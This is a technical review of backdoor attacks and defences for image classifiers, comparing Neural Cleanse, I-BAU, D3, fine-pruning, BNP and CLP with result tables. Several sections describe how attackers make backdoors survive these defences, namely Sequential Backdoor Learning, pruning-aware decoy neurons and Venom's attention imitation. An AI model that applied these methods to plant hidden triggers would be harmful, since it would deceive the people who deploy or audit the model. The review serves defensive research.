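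Neural Cleanse's comparison needs most labels to be free of backdoors and the trigger to be small. When an attack meets both conditions, the method can work very well. In the results above, it cut the ASR of BadNets on CIFAR-10 from 93.79% to 0.90%, although accuracy also fell from 91.82% to 57.22%. For SSBA and WaNet on CIFAR-10, accuracy and ASR did not change at all, presumably because the search flagged no label and the method made no repair. But it removed SSBA almost completely on Tiny ImageNet, so failure on one dataset doesn't imply failure on another.

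I-BAU drops the search over labels. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, wrote the whole repair as one problem, in which θ stands for the weights and δ for a change to the image:

minimise over θ: the maximum, for all ‖δ‖ ≤ C, of the average loss on (xᵢ + δ, yᵢ)

The inner part of I-BAU finds the single pattern δ that most harms the model's classification when added to every clean image xᵢ. The outer part adjusts the weights so that even this pattern does little harm. This resembles training a model to resist ordinary adversarial examples, except that I-BAU uses one pattern for all images instead of a separate one for each, because a trigger has to work on any image. The defender doesn't know the target label, so the inner part searches for a pattern that causes any wrong label, not a particular one. This also lets I-BAU handle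 several targets at once.

The simplest way to solve the problem is to alternate, finding δ and then training against it. Zeng and colleagues ran this version 20 times and got erratic results. One cause is that the best δ depends on the weights, which the alternating method ignores whenever it updates them. I-BAU therefore uses a gradient with two terms:

direct effect of the weights on the loss + (how δ responds to the weights) × (effect of δ on the loss)

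The second term is expensive to compute exactly, so the program approximates it in a few rounds.

The benefit is clearest where the assumptions behind Neural Cleanse fail. In one test on CIFAR-10, the trigger moved every class to the next one, so all ten labels were targets. The ASR was 85.02% without a defence, 82.88% after Neural Cleanse and 10.46% after I-BAU. In another test, with a TrojanNN watermark as the trigger and only 100 clean images, Neural Cleanse left ASR at 99.92% while I-BAU cut it to 4.00%. But accuracy fell from 84.92% to 76.9%, whereas with 5,000 clean images it fell only to 83.58%.

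I-BAU is much less reliable on larger datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, the average ASR after I-BAU was 60.54%, and Zhu, Wei and colleagues suspect that larger images make the search for δ harder. I-BAU also did poorly in Abad and colleagues' ImageNet-1K runs, where its default settings left the model with almost no accuracy.

### Distance-Driven Detoxification: leaving the neighbourhood

So far the explanation for fine-tuning's failures has been small gradients, made worse by small clean sets. Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, took data shortage out of the question by fine-tuning on all the clean samples they had. They used backdoors from BadNets, WaNet, Input-aware and SSBA, and then examined the straight line through weight space from the backdoored model to the fine-tuned one:

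θ(t) = θ_start + t × (θ_tuned − θ_start)

The line starts at the backdoored model at t = 0, passes through the fine-tuned model at t = 1, and reaches a model twice as far from the backdoored one at t = 2. They measured two losses along it. The clean loss is the usual one. The backdoor loss is low when triggered images get the target label, so a defender wants it to be high.

Between t = 0 and t = 1, the clean loss fell steadily, but the backdoor loss stayed low for every attack except BadNets. Fine-tuning had improved the weights for clean images but left them in the region where the backdoor works. Somewhat beyond t = 1, the backdoor loss rose sharply and ASR fell, while the clean loss hardly changed, so fine-tuning had moved the weights in a useful direction but not far enough.

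It is unclear how general this is, because plain fine-tuning did remove WaNet in experiments by Zhu, Wei and colleagues. Whether the same attack survives fine-tuning evidently depends on how the model was trained and tuned.

The theoretical explanation is short. Suppose the attacker's training ended at a minimum of the backdoor loss. The slope there is zero, so for small moves only the curvature matters:

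rise in backdoor loss ≈ ½ t² × dᵀHd

Here d is the fine-tuned weights minus the starting weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the backdoor loss, which measures how sharply that loss curves upwards. Doubling d quadruples the increase in the backdoor loss.

Distance-Driven Detoxification, or D3, turns this into a defence. It looks for the weights farthest from the starting point that still keep the clean loss below a limit. Taken literally, that goal has bad solutions. Multiplying a layer's weights by ten would move them a long way and hardly change which class wins, so D3 holds the size of the chosen weights fixed. Moving the whole network would also overfit a small clean set, so D3 measures distance only in one or a few layers, usually near the output. Finally, a strict limit on the loss is hard to enforce during training, so the program minimises

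−distance + λ × max(0, clean loss − limit)

where λ sets the penalty for exceeding the limit.

The limit applies to the average clean loss, so the model can perform badly on one class while performing well on others. This may be why D3 damaged a single class so badly in the tests by Song and colleagues.

### Sequential Backdoor Learning: rehearsing the defence in advance

In the same formula, the rise in backdoor loss depends on the curvature H and the displacement d, and an attacker who controls training can reduce both. Pham and colleagues do this with Sequential Backdoor Learning (SBL). They treat the backdoor as the first task and the defender's fine-tuning as the second, then apply methods developed to keep networks from forgetting.

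They divided each training set into three parts. The first, 85% of the images, mixes clean and poisoned examples. The second, 10%, is clean and belongs to the attacker. The last 5% is the clean set that the simulated defender uses. For CIFAR-10, the three parts contain 42,500, 5,000 and 2,500 images.

The first step learns the backdoor and the official task together on the mixed part, D₀. It uses sharpness-aware minimisation, the technique that gives FT-SAM its name:

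θ₀ = the weights θ that minimise the maximum of L(D₀; θ + ε), for all ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

The attacker looks for weights at which the model gives both clean and triggered images the intended labels, and still does so after any small change to the weights. Such a region of the loss is called flat. A defender who applies the technique to clean images alone doesn't protect the backdoor in this way.

The second step rehearses the defence. Starting from θ₀, the attacker trains on the clean part, D₁, at a tenth of the earlier learning rate and with a penalty R for moving away:

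θ₁ = the weights θ that minimise L(D₁; θ) + R(θ₀, θ)

In the version with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the penalty is

R = Σⱼ Fⱼ (θⱼ − θ₀ⱼ)²

Fⱼ estimates how important weight j is for the mixed data, which include the poisoned images, so the penalty discourages changes to weights the backdoor depends on and leaves others free to adapt. Pham and colleagues also tried rehearsal with no penalty, a penalty on changes in the model's output scores for clean images, and a method that keeps 512 examples from D₀ and blocks any update that conflicts with them.

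After the second step, the model has already adapted to clean images without poison. When the defender supplies more of them, the gradient is small, so the weights don't go far, and the flatness from the first step means that a short move does little to the backdoor. Pham and colleagues put this as a bound on how much the loss on D₀ can rise when fine-tuning takes the model from θ₁ to θ_F:

rise ≤ ½ × (largest curvature at θ₁) × ‖θ_F − θ₁‖²

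They present it as a heuristic, since it assumes that the slope at θ₁ is zero and ignores higher-order terms.

Two measurements support it. The first tracked ASR and accuracy along a straight line through weight space from a model to its fine-tuned version, as Wei, Liu and Zha did. For an ordinary BadNets model, ASR fell almost to zero along the line while accuracy stayed level, whereas for an SBL model ASR stayed high throughout. The second measured the size of the gradient during fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01. Early in fine-tuning, the gradient was much larger for ordinary models than for SBL models on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB.

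### How much survived

The table shows results for BadNets on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR, in per cent. The third and fourth rows each leave out one of the two steps.

| How the attacker trained | No defence | Fine-tuning at 0.005 | Fine-tuning at 0.01 | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.54 / 99.64 | 90.17 / 14.08 | 88.68 / 1.79 | 90.25 / 2.50 |
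| Full SBL, with EWC | 92.09 / 100 | 91.90 / 100 | 91.68 / 100 | 91.75 / 100 |
| Rehearsal with EWC, no flatness | 91.69 / 99.99 | 91.36 / 96.31 | 91.01 / 40.52 | 91.27 / 6.13 |
| Flatness, no rehearsal | 90.20 / 100 | 87.59 / 28.6 | 88.22 / 3.14 | 90.49 / 99.99 |

After fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01, the attack success rate was 1.79% for the backdoor planted by ordinary training and 100% for the one planted by the full method. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) didn't weaken the full method's backdoor either.

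The two steps protect the backdoor against different defences. Rehearsal alone gave partial protection against plain fine-tuning but almost none against FT-SAM. With flatness alone, the backdoor survived FT-SAM intact but collapsed under plain fine-tuning at 0.01, although FT-SAM is supposed to be the stronger defence. A defender who used only the method with the best published average would not have removed this backdoor.

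The method does not always need the EWC penalty. On CIFAR-10, rehearsal without it also gave an ASR of 100%, as long as the first step had found a flat region and the rehearsal used a low learning rate. The penalty helps when one of these is missing. Without flatness, ASR after fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01 was 23.19% with no penalty and 40.52% with EWC. When Pham and colleagues raised the rehearsal's own learning rate to 0.01, rehearsal without a penalty erased the backdoor before any defender had changed the model, leaving an ASR of 7.07%. EWC kept ASR at 82.09%, but clean accuracy fell to 85.32%, so the attacker has a learning-rate problem similar to the defender's.

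The defender can't tell from accuracy that the backdoor still works. After fine-tuning at 0.01, the SBL model scored 91.68% and the ordinary one 88.68%, so the model with the working backdoor looked like the more successful repair.

The result was similar in other set-ups. On CIFAR-10, ASR after fine-tuning at 0.01 was 100% with the Blended attack and 97.96% with SIG. On GTSRB, the EWC version kept an ASR of 100% for every trigger and defence in the comparison. Poisoning only 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data still gave an ASR of 99.90% after fine-tuning at 0.01. Fine-tuning for up to 200 passes didn't help the defender either. The lowest ASR on CIFAR-10 was 88.77%, with SIG on ResNet-20, a smaller network.

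On ImageNet-10, the backdoors were less durable. These figures are for the EWC version, again with accuracy first.

| Trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning at 0.005 | Fine-tuning at 0.01 | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 89.15 / 100 | 87.08 / 99.83 | 85.19 / 76.54 | 83.62 / 86.28 |
| Blended | 88.12 / 97.35 | 86.23 / 81.67 | 81.88 / 74.06 | 82.96 / 46.79 |
| SIG | 89.23 / 99.83 | 87.38 / 97.56 | 83.00 / 76.79 | 81.38 / 88.29 |

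FT-SAM removed about half of the Blended backdoor, and NAD brought SIG down to 57.74%. The changes in accuracy suggest why. Fine-tuning barely changed the SBL model's accuracy on CIFAR-10, but here it lowered it by four to six points at the higher rate, so the weights must have moved to values where the model behaves differently. The model probably kept adjusting to the peculiarities of the roughly 500 clean images, and rehearsal on a different thousand images couldn't prepare it for that.

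An attacker who can try more than once can still use a backdoor with an ASR of 47%. That rate is also far above the 1.41% that FT-SAM left after ordinary training, but the ordinarily trained model's accuracy had dropped to 66.08%, so it would have been of little use to the defender.

### What the tests leave open

All of these methods require an attacker who controls training. Someone who can only add poisoned images can't choose the optimiser or arrange a rehearsal, and Pham and colleagues leave attacks that use only poisoned data to future work.

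They also tested only a few defences: plain fine-tuning, NAD, FT-SAM and a simple pruning of the last layer. Their highest learning rate for fine-tuning was 0.01, a fifth of what Xu and colleagues needed for ordinary BadNets, so a defender might reasonably go higher and accept some loss of accuracy. Their FT-SAM was also milder than the original, with a learning rate of 0.005 instead of 0.01 and a ρ of 0.05 instead of 2. The two values of ρ aren't directly comparable if only one scales with the weights, but FT-SAM's developers warned about small values, so it is risky to conclude that FT-SAM would also fail at its original settings.

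The simulated defender's images came from the same dataset as the attacker's rehearsal images, whereas a real attacker has to guess what the defender will use. Images from another source should produce larger gradients, which would weaken the protection by an unknown amount. The tables also give only one figure per combination and don't show the variation between runs.

The tests don't include SEAM, Neural Cleanse, I-BAU or D3, but there is reason to expect the first three to do better than plain fine-tuning. SBL keeps the gradient small on correctly labelled clean images. SEAM uses random labels, which produce a large loss however well the model fits clean data. Neural Cleanse and I-BAU train on images that carry a pattern resembling the trigger, and if the pattern is close enough, a model with a working backdoor gets those images badly wrong. Neither step of SBL hides a BadNets patch from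 a search for such a pattern. This argument rests only on how the methods work, and flatness could still slow the repair.

The prediction is less clear for D3, which moves the weights away whether or not the gradient on clean images is small. This defeats the rehearsal, but in a flat region D3 has to move them further before the backdoor fails.

Later work offers little more evidence. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) compares removal methods on Tiny ImageNet but doesn't include SBL. The attacks it tests are BadNets, TrojanNN, Blended, WaNet, Input-aware and LIRA, which trains its trigger generator together with the model. MAIL-Research, the group at VinUniversity in Vietnam that developed SBL, has asked other researchers to look for countermeasures. Until someone tests the stronger defences against SBL, a defender who fine-tunes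 a stranger's model at a low learning rate and sees accuracy hold steady learns almost nothing about whether a backdoor remains.

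## Pruning suspect neurons, and backdoors that share neurons with normal classification

Fine-tuning removes a backdoor only if it moves the weights far enough, and on a clean set the gradients are often too small for that. Pruning doesn't depend on gradients, because the defender sets the chosen weights to zero. In an image network, the defender usually removes whole channels. A channel is one filter and the map of responses it produces across the image, and most papers call it a neuron. A trained network can lose many neurons with little effect on its accuracy, but without the trigger it is hard to find the ones that the backdoor needs and ordinary classification doesn't.

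### Neurons that clean images leave idle

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, reasoned that a network that can learn a backdoor on top of its ordinary task must have spare capacity. In the networks they used, a neuron outputs zero whenever its input is negative, and they call a neuron dormant when this happens. If the backdoor uses neurons that only the trigger activates, as Gu and colleagues had found in their road-sign network, those neurons are dormant on clean images, so a defender can find them using clean images alone.

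The defender runs the clean set through the network, records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and removes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active. After each removal, the defender measures clean accuracy and stops once it falls below a chosen limit. At first, clean accuracy and attack success stay the same, because neither clean nor triggered images activate the neurons being removed. Then attack success falls while clean accuracy holds. Eventually clean accuracy falls too, because the only neurons left are ones that clean images activate.

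Liu and colleagues tried this on three backdoors. A pair of sunglasses made a face-recognition network identify any wearer as one chosen person. A noise pattern made a speech network classify each spoken digit as the next one. A Post-it note made a traffic-sign network misclassify signs. This last backdoor had no target label, so they measured its success as the proportion of accuracy lost when the trigger was present.

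Attack success fell sharply once the layer had lost between 68% and 82% of its neurons. A defender without the trigger can't tell when this happens, so the rule is to keep pruning until accuracy falls. When Liu and colleagues stopped at an accuracy loss of just over 4%, attack success had fallen to 0% for faces, 13% for speech and 35% for traffic signs.

### Hiding the backdoor in busy neurons

Liu and colleagues then attacked their own defence. An attacker who expects the defender to remove idle neurons can remove them first, and so force the backdoor into the neurons that remain. This pruning-aware attack has four steps:

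1. Train the network on clean data.
2. Prune the dormant neurons.
3. Train the smaller network on poisoned data. If it can't learn both the ordinary task and the backdoor, put a neuron back and train again.
4. Restore all the pruned neurons, because the customer expects the architecture they ordered, and lower their biases so that they stay dormant on clean inputs.

The restored neurons act as decoys because the defender prunes them first, which leaves the backdoor intact. In the face network, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer were dormant on both clean and triggered images, and the rest processed both kinds of image.

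Pruning alone then stopped working. Pruning enough to disable the face backdoor reduced clean accuracy to below 23%. In the speech network, reducing attack success to 13% lowered accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the ordinary attack. For traffic signs, attack success stayed high even as accuracy fell. Making the backdoors resistant to pruning weakened only the traffic-sign backdoor before any defence was applied, lowering its success rate from 99% to 90%.

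*Fine-Pruning* proposed pruning the network and then fine-tuning it. Gradient descent changes a neuron's weights only if at least one image activates the neuron. When an ordinary backdoor sits in dormant neurons, fine-tuning leaves it unchanged but pruning removes it. If the attacker has moved the backdoor into neurons that clean images activate, pruning removes only the decoy neurons, but fine-tuning can change the ones that carry the backdoor. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then attack success, in per cent.

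| Network and attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 97.8 / 100 | 97.8 / 0 | 97.8 / 0 |
| Faces, pruning-aware | 97.4 / 99.8 | 97.8 / 0 | 97.7 / 0 |
| Speech, ordinary | 99.0 / 77.0 | 99.0 / 43.5 | 98.8 / 2.0 |
| Speech, pruning-aware | 98.8 / 78.0 | 98.8 / 52.0 | 98.6 / 0 |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 84.9 / 99.1 | 85.7 / 92.1 | 87.3 / 28.8 |
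| Traffic signs, pruning-aware | 82.0 / 89.9 | 87.2 / 41.9 | 87.4 / 36.6 |

Fine-pruning did at least as well as fine-tuning against every attack, and it took minutes, whereas training from scratch can take days. The remaining attack success rates of 29% and 37% for traffic signs overstate how well the backdoors survived, because any misclassification counted as a success in those attacks.

If sharing neurons with normal classification exposes a backdoor to fine-tuning, fine-tuning should work better against the pruning-aware attack than against the ordinary one. It did in the traffic-sign experiments, where it barely reduced the ordinary backdoor's success but more than halved that of the pruning-aware one. In the speech experiments, it worked slightly worse against the pruning-aware attack, so sharing neurons doesn't always expose a backdoor to fine-tuning.

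Liu and colleagues also saw that an attacker might beat the combination by supplying weights close to a minimum of the clean loss where the backdoor still works. Fine-tuning starts from those weights and will settle at that minimum. Pham and colleagues later produced such weights by simulating the defence. Liu and colleagues suggested adding noise to the weights before fine-tuning, since enough noise must erase any backdoor, but they did not say how much a defender would need.

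### Recorded statistics and sensitive channels

Later methods look for other signs of a backdoor neuron. Many networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each neuron's output using a mean and a variance recorded during training. The model file therefore holds a summary of how each neuron behaved on the training data, including any poisoned images. Zheng, Tang and colleagues, in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, compare this summary with the neuron's behaviour on a small clean set. The two should agree for an ordinary neuron but differ for a backdoor neuron, because triggered images shifted the recorded values and the clean set contains none.

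Their method, BNP, treats both sets of values as bell curves and measures the gap between them by the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D = log(s/σ) + (σ² + (μ − m)²) / (2s²) − ½

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation on the clean set, and m and s are the recorded ones. If σ is 1 and the trigger raises a neuron's value by 10, a poisoning rate of 10% raises the recorded mean by 1 and the recorded variance to 10, so D is 0.75. At a rate of 0.3%, which Zhao and colleagues used for Adap-Blend, D falls to 0.016. A neuron that reacts strongly to the trigger may therefore be hard to spot if the attacker poisoned little of the data.

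BNP removes every neuron whose D is more than three standard deviations above its layer's average, or four on Tiny ImageNet, without retraining. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it reduced ASR to 7.03% or less for all seven attacks that Zheng and colleagues tried, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point each time. BNP used 500 clean images in that comparison, but ten were enough to remove BadNets, label-consistent (LC) and Blended backdoors. The repair took 0.39 seconds. On Tiny ImageNet, one attack, which uses reflections as triggers, still had an ASR of 23.79% after BNP.

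BNP works only if clean and triggered images produce clearly different averages in the backdoor neurons and nearly equal averages everywhere else. Its developers assume this, based on what they saw in ordinary backdoored networks. A defender also has to trust the recorded statistics, which are part of the file the attacker supplied.

The same researchers built another method, CLP, that needs no images at all. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, start from the observation that a small trigger has a large effect, so some channel in the network must be unusually sensitive to its input. The Lipschitz constant expresses this sensitivity. It is the largest possible ratio between a change in the channel's output and the change in the image that caused it. Computing it exactly is hard, but the weights give an upper bound:

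sensitivity of channel k in layer l ≤ ‖wₖ‖ × σ(W₁) × … × σ(Wₗ₋₁)

In this formula, wₖ stands for the channel's own weights, and σ(W) is the most an earlier layer can stretch its input. All the channels in a layer have the same earlier layers, so the defender only has to compare the channels' own weights. CLP prunes a channel if its value exceeds the layer's average by more than u standard deviations, with u set to 3 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on Tiny ImageNet.

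To check the idea, Zheng and colleagues measured how much the trigger changed each channel's activation in a BadNets model. Most of the channels with extreme changes also had abnormally high sensitivity bounds. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, CLP cut mean ASR from 98.72% to 2.81%, while accuracy fell from 94.03% to 93.36%. On Tiny ImageNet, ASR fell from 97.47% to 1.89%. The repair took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor.

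The right value of u depends on the attack and the network. The usable range was narrowest for the LC attack, perhaps because its channels stand out less. The best value for VGG-16 was about 9, which didn't work on other architectures, but values between 3 and 4 worked reasonably well on most of them. As u approaches zero, CLP removes nearly every channel, and the ASR of some attacks jumps to 100%, which can happen when pruning ruins the network.

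Zhao and colleagues, who built Venom, got much weaker results from both methods, even against ordinary backdoors. On CIFAR-10 with VGG19-BN, mean ASR was 77.48% after BNP and 55.22% after CLP. BadNets still had an ASR of 95.14% after BNP, whereas BNP's developers had reported 1.60%. The choice of network probably doesn't fully explain the gap, because the averages were almost as high on PreActResNet18, a close relative of ResNet-18. Differences in thresholds, code or training may have contributed, but Zhao and colleagues don't discuss them as reasons for the gap. Users can't assume that BNP or CLP will reduce an unknown model's ASR to 3%.

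### Venom: imitating the target class from the inside

The pruning-aware attack forces clean and triggered images through the same neurons, but triggered images can still activate them in unusual ways. Liu and colleagues point out that a backdoor could depend on how strongly a neuron fires, not just on whether it fires. Venom goes further by training the model so that triggered images produce much the same activation patterns as genuine images of the target class. The attacker adds Venom to an existing attack, such as BadNets or WaNet, rather than using it as a new trigger.

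The attacker first trains a network on clean data for 5% of the planned training (four of 80 passes on CIFAR-10), which Zhao and colleagues call micro-training. The attacker saves a copy of this network to turn into the backdoored model, and also finishes the clean training to get a reference model with no backdoor. Zhao and colleagues argue that starting the backdoored model from random weights would be worse, because it would have to learn classification and the backdoor together, and this harder task would interfere with the imitation.

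Next, the attacker picks ten neurons in the reference model's last convolutional layer. A neuron counts as crucial for a class if its response maps for different images of that class have an average cosine similarity above 0.9. From the target class's crucial neurons, the attacker drops any with a similarity of 0.7 or more across images of all classes, since a neuron that reacts the same way to everything can't help tell classes apart. The attacker then ranks the rest by how many other classes they are also crucial for and keeps the top ten. This ties the backdoor to several classes, so damaging these neurons should harm classification of other classes as well as the target.

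Finally, the attacker trains the saved copy on poisoned data with two losses. One is the original attack's own loss. The other, the attention imitation loss, compares each training image that carries the target label with a random clean image of the target class:

imitation loss = Σₙ ‖ aₙ/‖aₙ‖₂ − rₙ/‖rₙ‖₂ ‖₁

The sum runs over the ten neurons. For neuron n, aₙ is the response map that the training image produces in the backdoored model, and rₙ is the map that the clean image produces in the reference model. Dividing each map by its length removes differences in overall strength, so the loss compares only the response patterns. For poisoned images, the loss trains the model to respond to the trigger with a pattern closer to that of the target class. For clean images of that class, it keeps the backdoored model's responses close to those of a model without a backdoor.

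The balance between the losses changes during training:

total loss = ω₁ × attack loss + ω₂ × β × imitation loss

ω₂ = cos(π/2 × t/T), and ω₁ = 2 − ω₂

The constant β makes the two losses equal in size at the start, t is the training step, and T is the number of steps in three passes over the data. Both weights start at 1, and ω₂ falls to 0.01 by about the end of the third pass and stays there. Zhao and colleagues chose this schedule because the imitation loss, which covers only ten neurons, falls much faster than the attack loss. They first tried an existing method that balances losses automatically, but ω₂ dropped below zero and training became unstable. With their schedule, the imitation loss has almost no weight for most of the training, so it probably mainly affects where the backdoor forms in the first few passes.

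If the coupling works, pruning the neurons that carry the backdoor also removes neurons needed to recognise the target class and several others. Fine-tuning on clean images strengthens the target class's usual activation patterns, and because triggered images now produce similar patterns, it may strengthen the backdoor too. The backdoor could therefore survive the fine-tuning that Liu and colleagues expected to remove it.

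### How much more of the backdoor survives

Zhao and colleagues added Venom to eight attacks: BadNets, Blended, TrojanNN, LC, SSBA, Input-aware, WaNet and Adap-Blend. They tested each attack against eight defences: fine-tuning, NAD, I-BAU, Neural Cleanse, fine-pruning, BNP, CLP and NPD, which inserts a small trained layer into the network to filter out the trigger's signal. They ran all 64 pairs of attack and defence in each of four set-ups: VGG19-BN on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, and PreActResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

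With no defence, Venom slightly increased both mean ASR, from 88.73% to 91.18%, and the accuracy lost to the attack, from 2.23 to 2.53 points. After the defences, the mean survivability score, which combines ASR with accuracy, was 39.10% for the ordinary attacks and 62.45% with Venom. The table gives ASR alone for VGG19-BN on CIFAR-10, averaged over the eight attacks.

| Defence | ASR, ordinary attacks | ASR, with Venom | Clean accuracy, ordinary → Venom |
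|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 31.77% | 77.21% | 89.98% → 90.71% |
| NAD | 38.15% | 74.86% | 89.20% → 90.28% |
| I-BAU | 28.47% | 55.13% | 87.55% → 88.48% |
| Neural Cleanse | 37.67% | 89.58% | 90.13% → 90.03% |
| Fine-pruning | 43.06% | 78.79% | 90.15% → 90.61% |
| BNP | 77.48% | 82.46% | 86.71% → 80.93% |
| CLP | 55.22% | 55.11% | 86.11% → 84.79% |
| NPD | 22.24% | 55.11% | 89.76% → 89.63% |
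| Mean | 41.76% | 71.03% | 88.70% → 88.18% |

The defences successfully repaired the model (ASR below 10%) in 21 of the 64 pairs with the ordinary attacks and in four with Venom. Venom also raised mean ASR after defence in the other three set-ups, from 33.78% to 64.40% on CIFAR-100, from 44.23% to 63.54% on GTSRB, and from 36.71% to 54.81% with PreActResNet18.

Fine-pruning weakened the ordinary TrojanNN backdoor as it removed more of the layer's neurons, and the backdoor was gone by the time 60% had been removed. With Venom, the attack success rate was still around 100% after 90% had been removed. Venom uses the neurons most active on clean images, which fine-pruning removes last.

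Before fine-tuning, the LC model recognised only 1% of clean images of the target class because it had come to depend on the trigger. Fine-tuning raised that figure to 88.20% and cut ASR from 99.46% to 26.59%. With Venom, fine-tuning also restored the class, but ASR was still 85.72%. A defender who saw the class recover would naturally think the repair had worked.

Venom also weakened Neural Cleanse, which had looked promising against backdoors that only resist forgetting. Neural Cleanse flagged no suspicious label for six of the eight Venom attacks. It flagged the right label for Venom-BadNets, but the trigger it reconstructed differed from the real one in shape and position, and ASR after the repair was 67.73%, compared with 14.19% for ordinary BadNets. Heat maps of the regions behind the network's decision highlighted the trigger for ordinary BadNets and Input-aware, but with Venom they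 highlighted the object in the picture, so a defender checking them by eye would see nothing odd.

A little evidence comes from larger images. Zhao and colleagues tested BadNets on a face-recognition network with 500 people and images of 512 by 512 pixels. After fine-pruning, the ASR was 11.00% for BadNets alone and 75.82% with Venom. After fine-tuning, it was 3.00% and 41.22%, respectively.

### Does removing the backdoor really cost accuracy?

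Zhao and colleagues write that any defence that removes a Venom backdoor will inevitably damage clean accuracy. Some of their results support this. On PreActResNet18, CLP cut the ASR of Venom-BadNets to 8.02%, but accuracy fell from 89.94% to 60.18%. For ordinary BadNets, CLP cut the ASR to 14.59% and kept accuracy at 90.76%.

Their tables also contain clear exceptions. On PreActResNet18, plain fine-tuning cut Venom-TrojanNN's ASR from 99.99% to 3.19%, while accuracy fell only from 93.76% to 93.40%. On the same network, I-BAU reduced Venom-BadNets's ASR to 1.76% and lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points. On VGG19-BN with CIFAR-10, it reduced Venom-SSBA's ASR to 8.20% and lowered accuracy by less than two points. So the coupling makes it less likely that a defense can remove the backdoor with little loss of accuracy, but doesn't rule it out. One reason may be that Venom ties together only ten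 neurons in a single layer, while the trigger must still act through all the earlier layers, which the imitation loss affects only indirectly.

The results also depend heavily on the network. The same fine-tuning that removed Venom-TrojanNN from PreActResNet18 left it with an ASR of 96.97% on VGG19-BN. After NPD, mean ASR with Venom was 14.48% on PreActResNet18, where accuracy stayed at about 90%, compared with 55.11% on VGG19-BN. A defender therefore has more reason to attempt a repair on a network like PreActResNet18, although individual ASRs there still ranged from almost zero to 42.66%.

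### Where Venom makes the attack weaker

Venom fails most clearly against CLP. On CIFAR-10 with VGG19-BN, the mean ASR after CLP was 55.11% with Venom and 55.22% without it, though the ASRs of individual attacks changed greatly in both directions. Venom raised the LC attack's ASR from 0.01% to 64.42%, and Blended's and TrojanNN's by about 18 points each. But it nearly halved WaNet's, and lowered Input-aware's from 43.91% to 3.92% and BadNets' from 34.03% to 3.02%.

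The results for BadNets and Input-aware in all four set-ups help show whether this was an accident. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then ASR after CLP, in per cent.

| Set-up | BadNets | Venom-BadNets | Input-aware | Venom-Input-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19-BN, CIFAR-10 | 89.11 / 34.03 | 73.11 / 3.02 | 89.86 / 43.91 | 84.81 / 3.92 |
| VGG19-BN, CIFAR-100 | 56.91 / 85.17 | 25.67 / 23.75 | 49.46 / 43.72 | 33.40 / 17.89 |
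| VGG19-BN, GTSRB | 97.54 / 15.76 | 97.74 / 2.38 | 96.30 / 17.49 | 95.96 / 66.75 |
| PreActResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 90.76 / 14.59 | 60.18 / 8.02 | 90.31 / 3.03 | 89.98 / 38.60 |

Venom made BadNets easier for CLP to remove in all four set-ups. The defended model lost a lot of accuracy in three of them, but almost none on GTSRB. Venom weakened Input-aware in two set-ups and strengthened it in the other two, so the fall from 43.91% to 3.92% doesn't generalise.

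Zhao and colleagues report the failure without explaining it. A plausible reason is that CLP examines weights, not activations. Venom makes the last convolutional layer respond to a triggered image as if it showed the target class. To produce that response from a patch a few pixels wide, some earlier channel may have to react very strongly to the patch, and CLP is designed to find such channels. If so, Venom would help least when the trigger is small and local, as in BadNets. But TrojanNN also uses a local patch, and Venom did help it against CLP on VGG19-BN, so the trigger's size can't be the whole explanation.

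The results against BNP are also weaker evidence for Venom than they seem. Venom raised mean ASR from 77.48% to 82.46%, but BNP had already failed against most of the ordinary attacks, so Venom had little room to improve. Input-aware was the only attack that BNP removed on VGG19-BN with CIFAR-10, and adding Venom raised its ASR after BNP only from 3.44% to 3.64%. Against NPD, adding Venom lowered Input-aware's ASR from 50.12% to 15.30%.

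This gives defenders a reason to try pruning methods that rely on different signs, even after one has failed. But they can't tell from clean accuracy which method worked. CLP, for example, left Venom-Blended with a clean accuracy of 89.78% and an attack success rate of 97.81%.

### Which parts of Venom matter

Zhao and colleagues tested what each step contributes by leaving out one at a time, using VGG19-BN on CIFAR-10. The figures are survivability scores averaged over all eight attacks and eight defences, calculated from their results for each attack.

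| Version | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary attacks, no Venom | 41.1% |
| Full Venom | 69.7% |
| Without micro-training | 57.3% |
| With ten random neurons | 58.8% |
| With both loss weights fixed at 1 | 50.8% |

The changing weights matter most. With fixed weights, Venom loses about two-thirds of its advantage, and Adap-Blend does slightly worse than it does without Venom. Without micro-training, Input-aware's score falls to 16.09%, below the ordinary attack's 28.40%.

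Ten neurons picked at random from the same layer still gave about three-fifths of Venom's improvement. Much of the protection must therefore come from making triggered images resemble the target class in the last layer generally, whichever neurons the attacker uses. The coupling argument, that the backdoor survives because it shares neurons normal classification can't do without, can explain only part of the effect. Selecting neurons carefully does add protection, especially for BadNets, where using random neurons instead reduced the score from 64.95% to 43.26%.

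The selection procedure found no crucial neurons in the early layers. Among the last four convolutional layers, the deepest generally gave the best protection. Spreading the imitation over two layers lowered the mean score by 10.60 points, and three or four layers also did worse than one. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the training objectives for different layers conflict. Raising the number of neurons from 10 to as many as 150 made little difference for most attacks.

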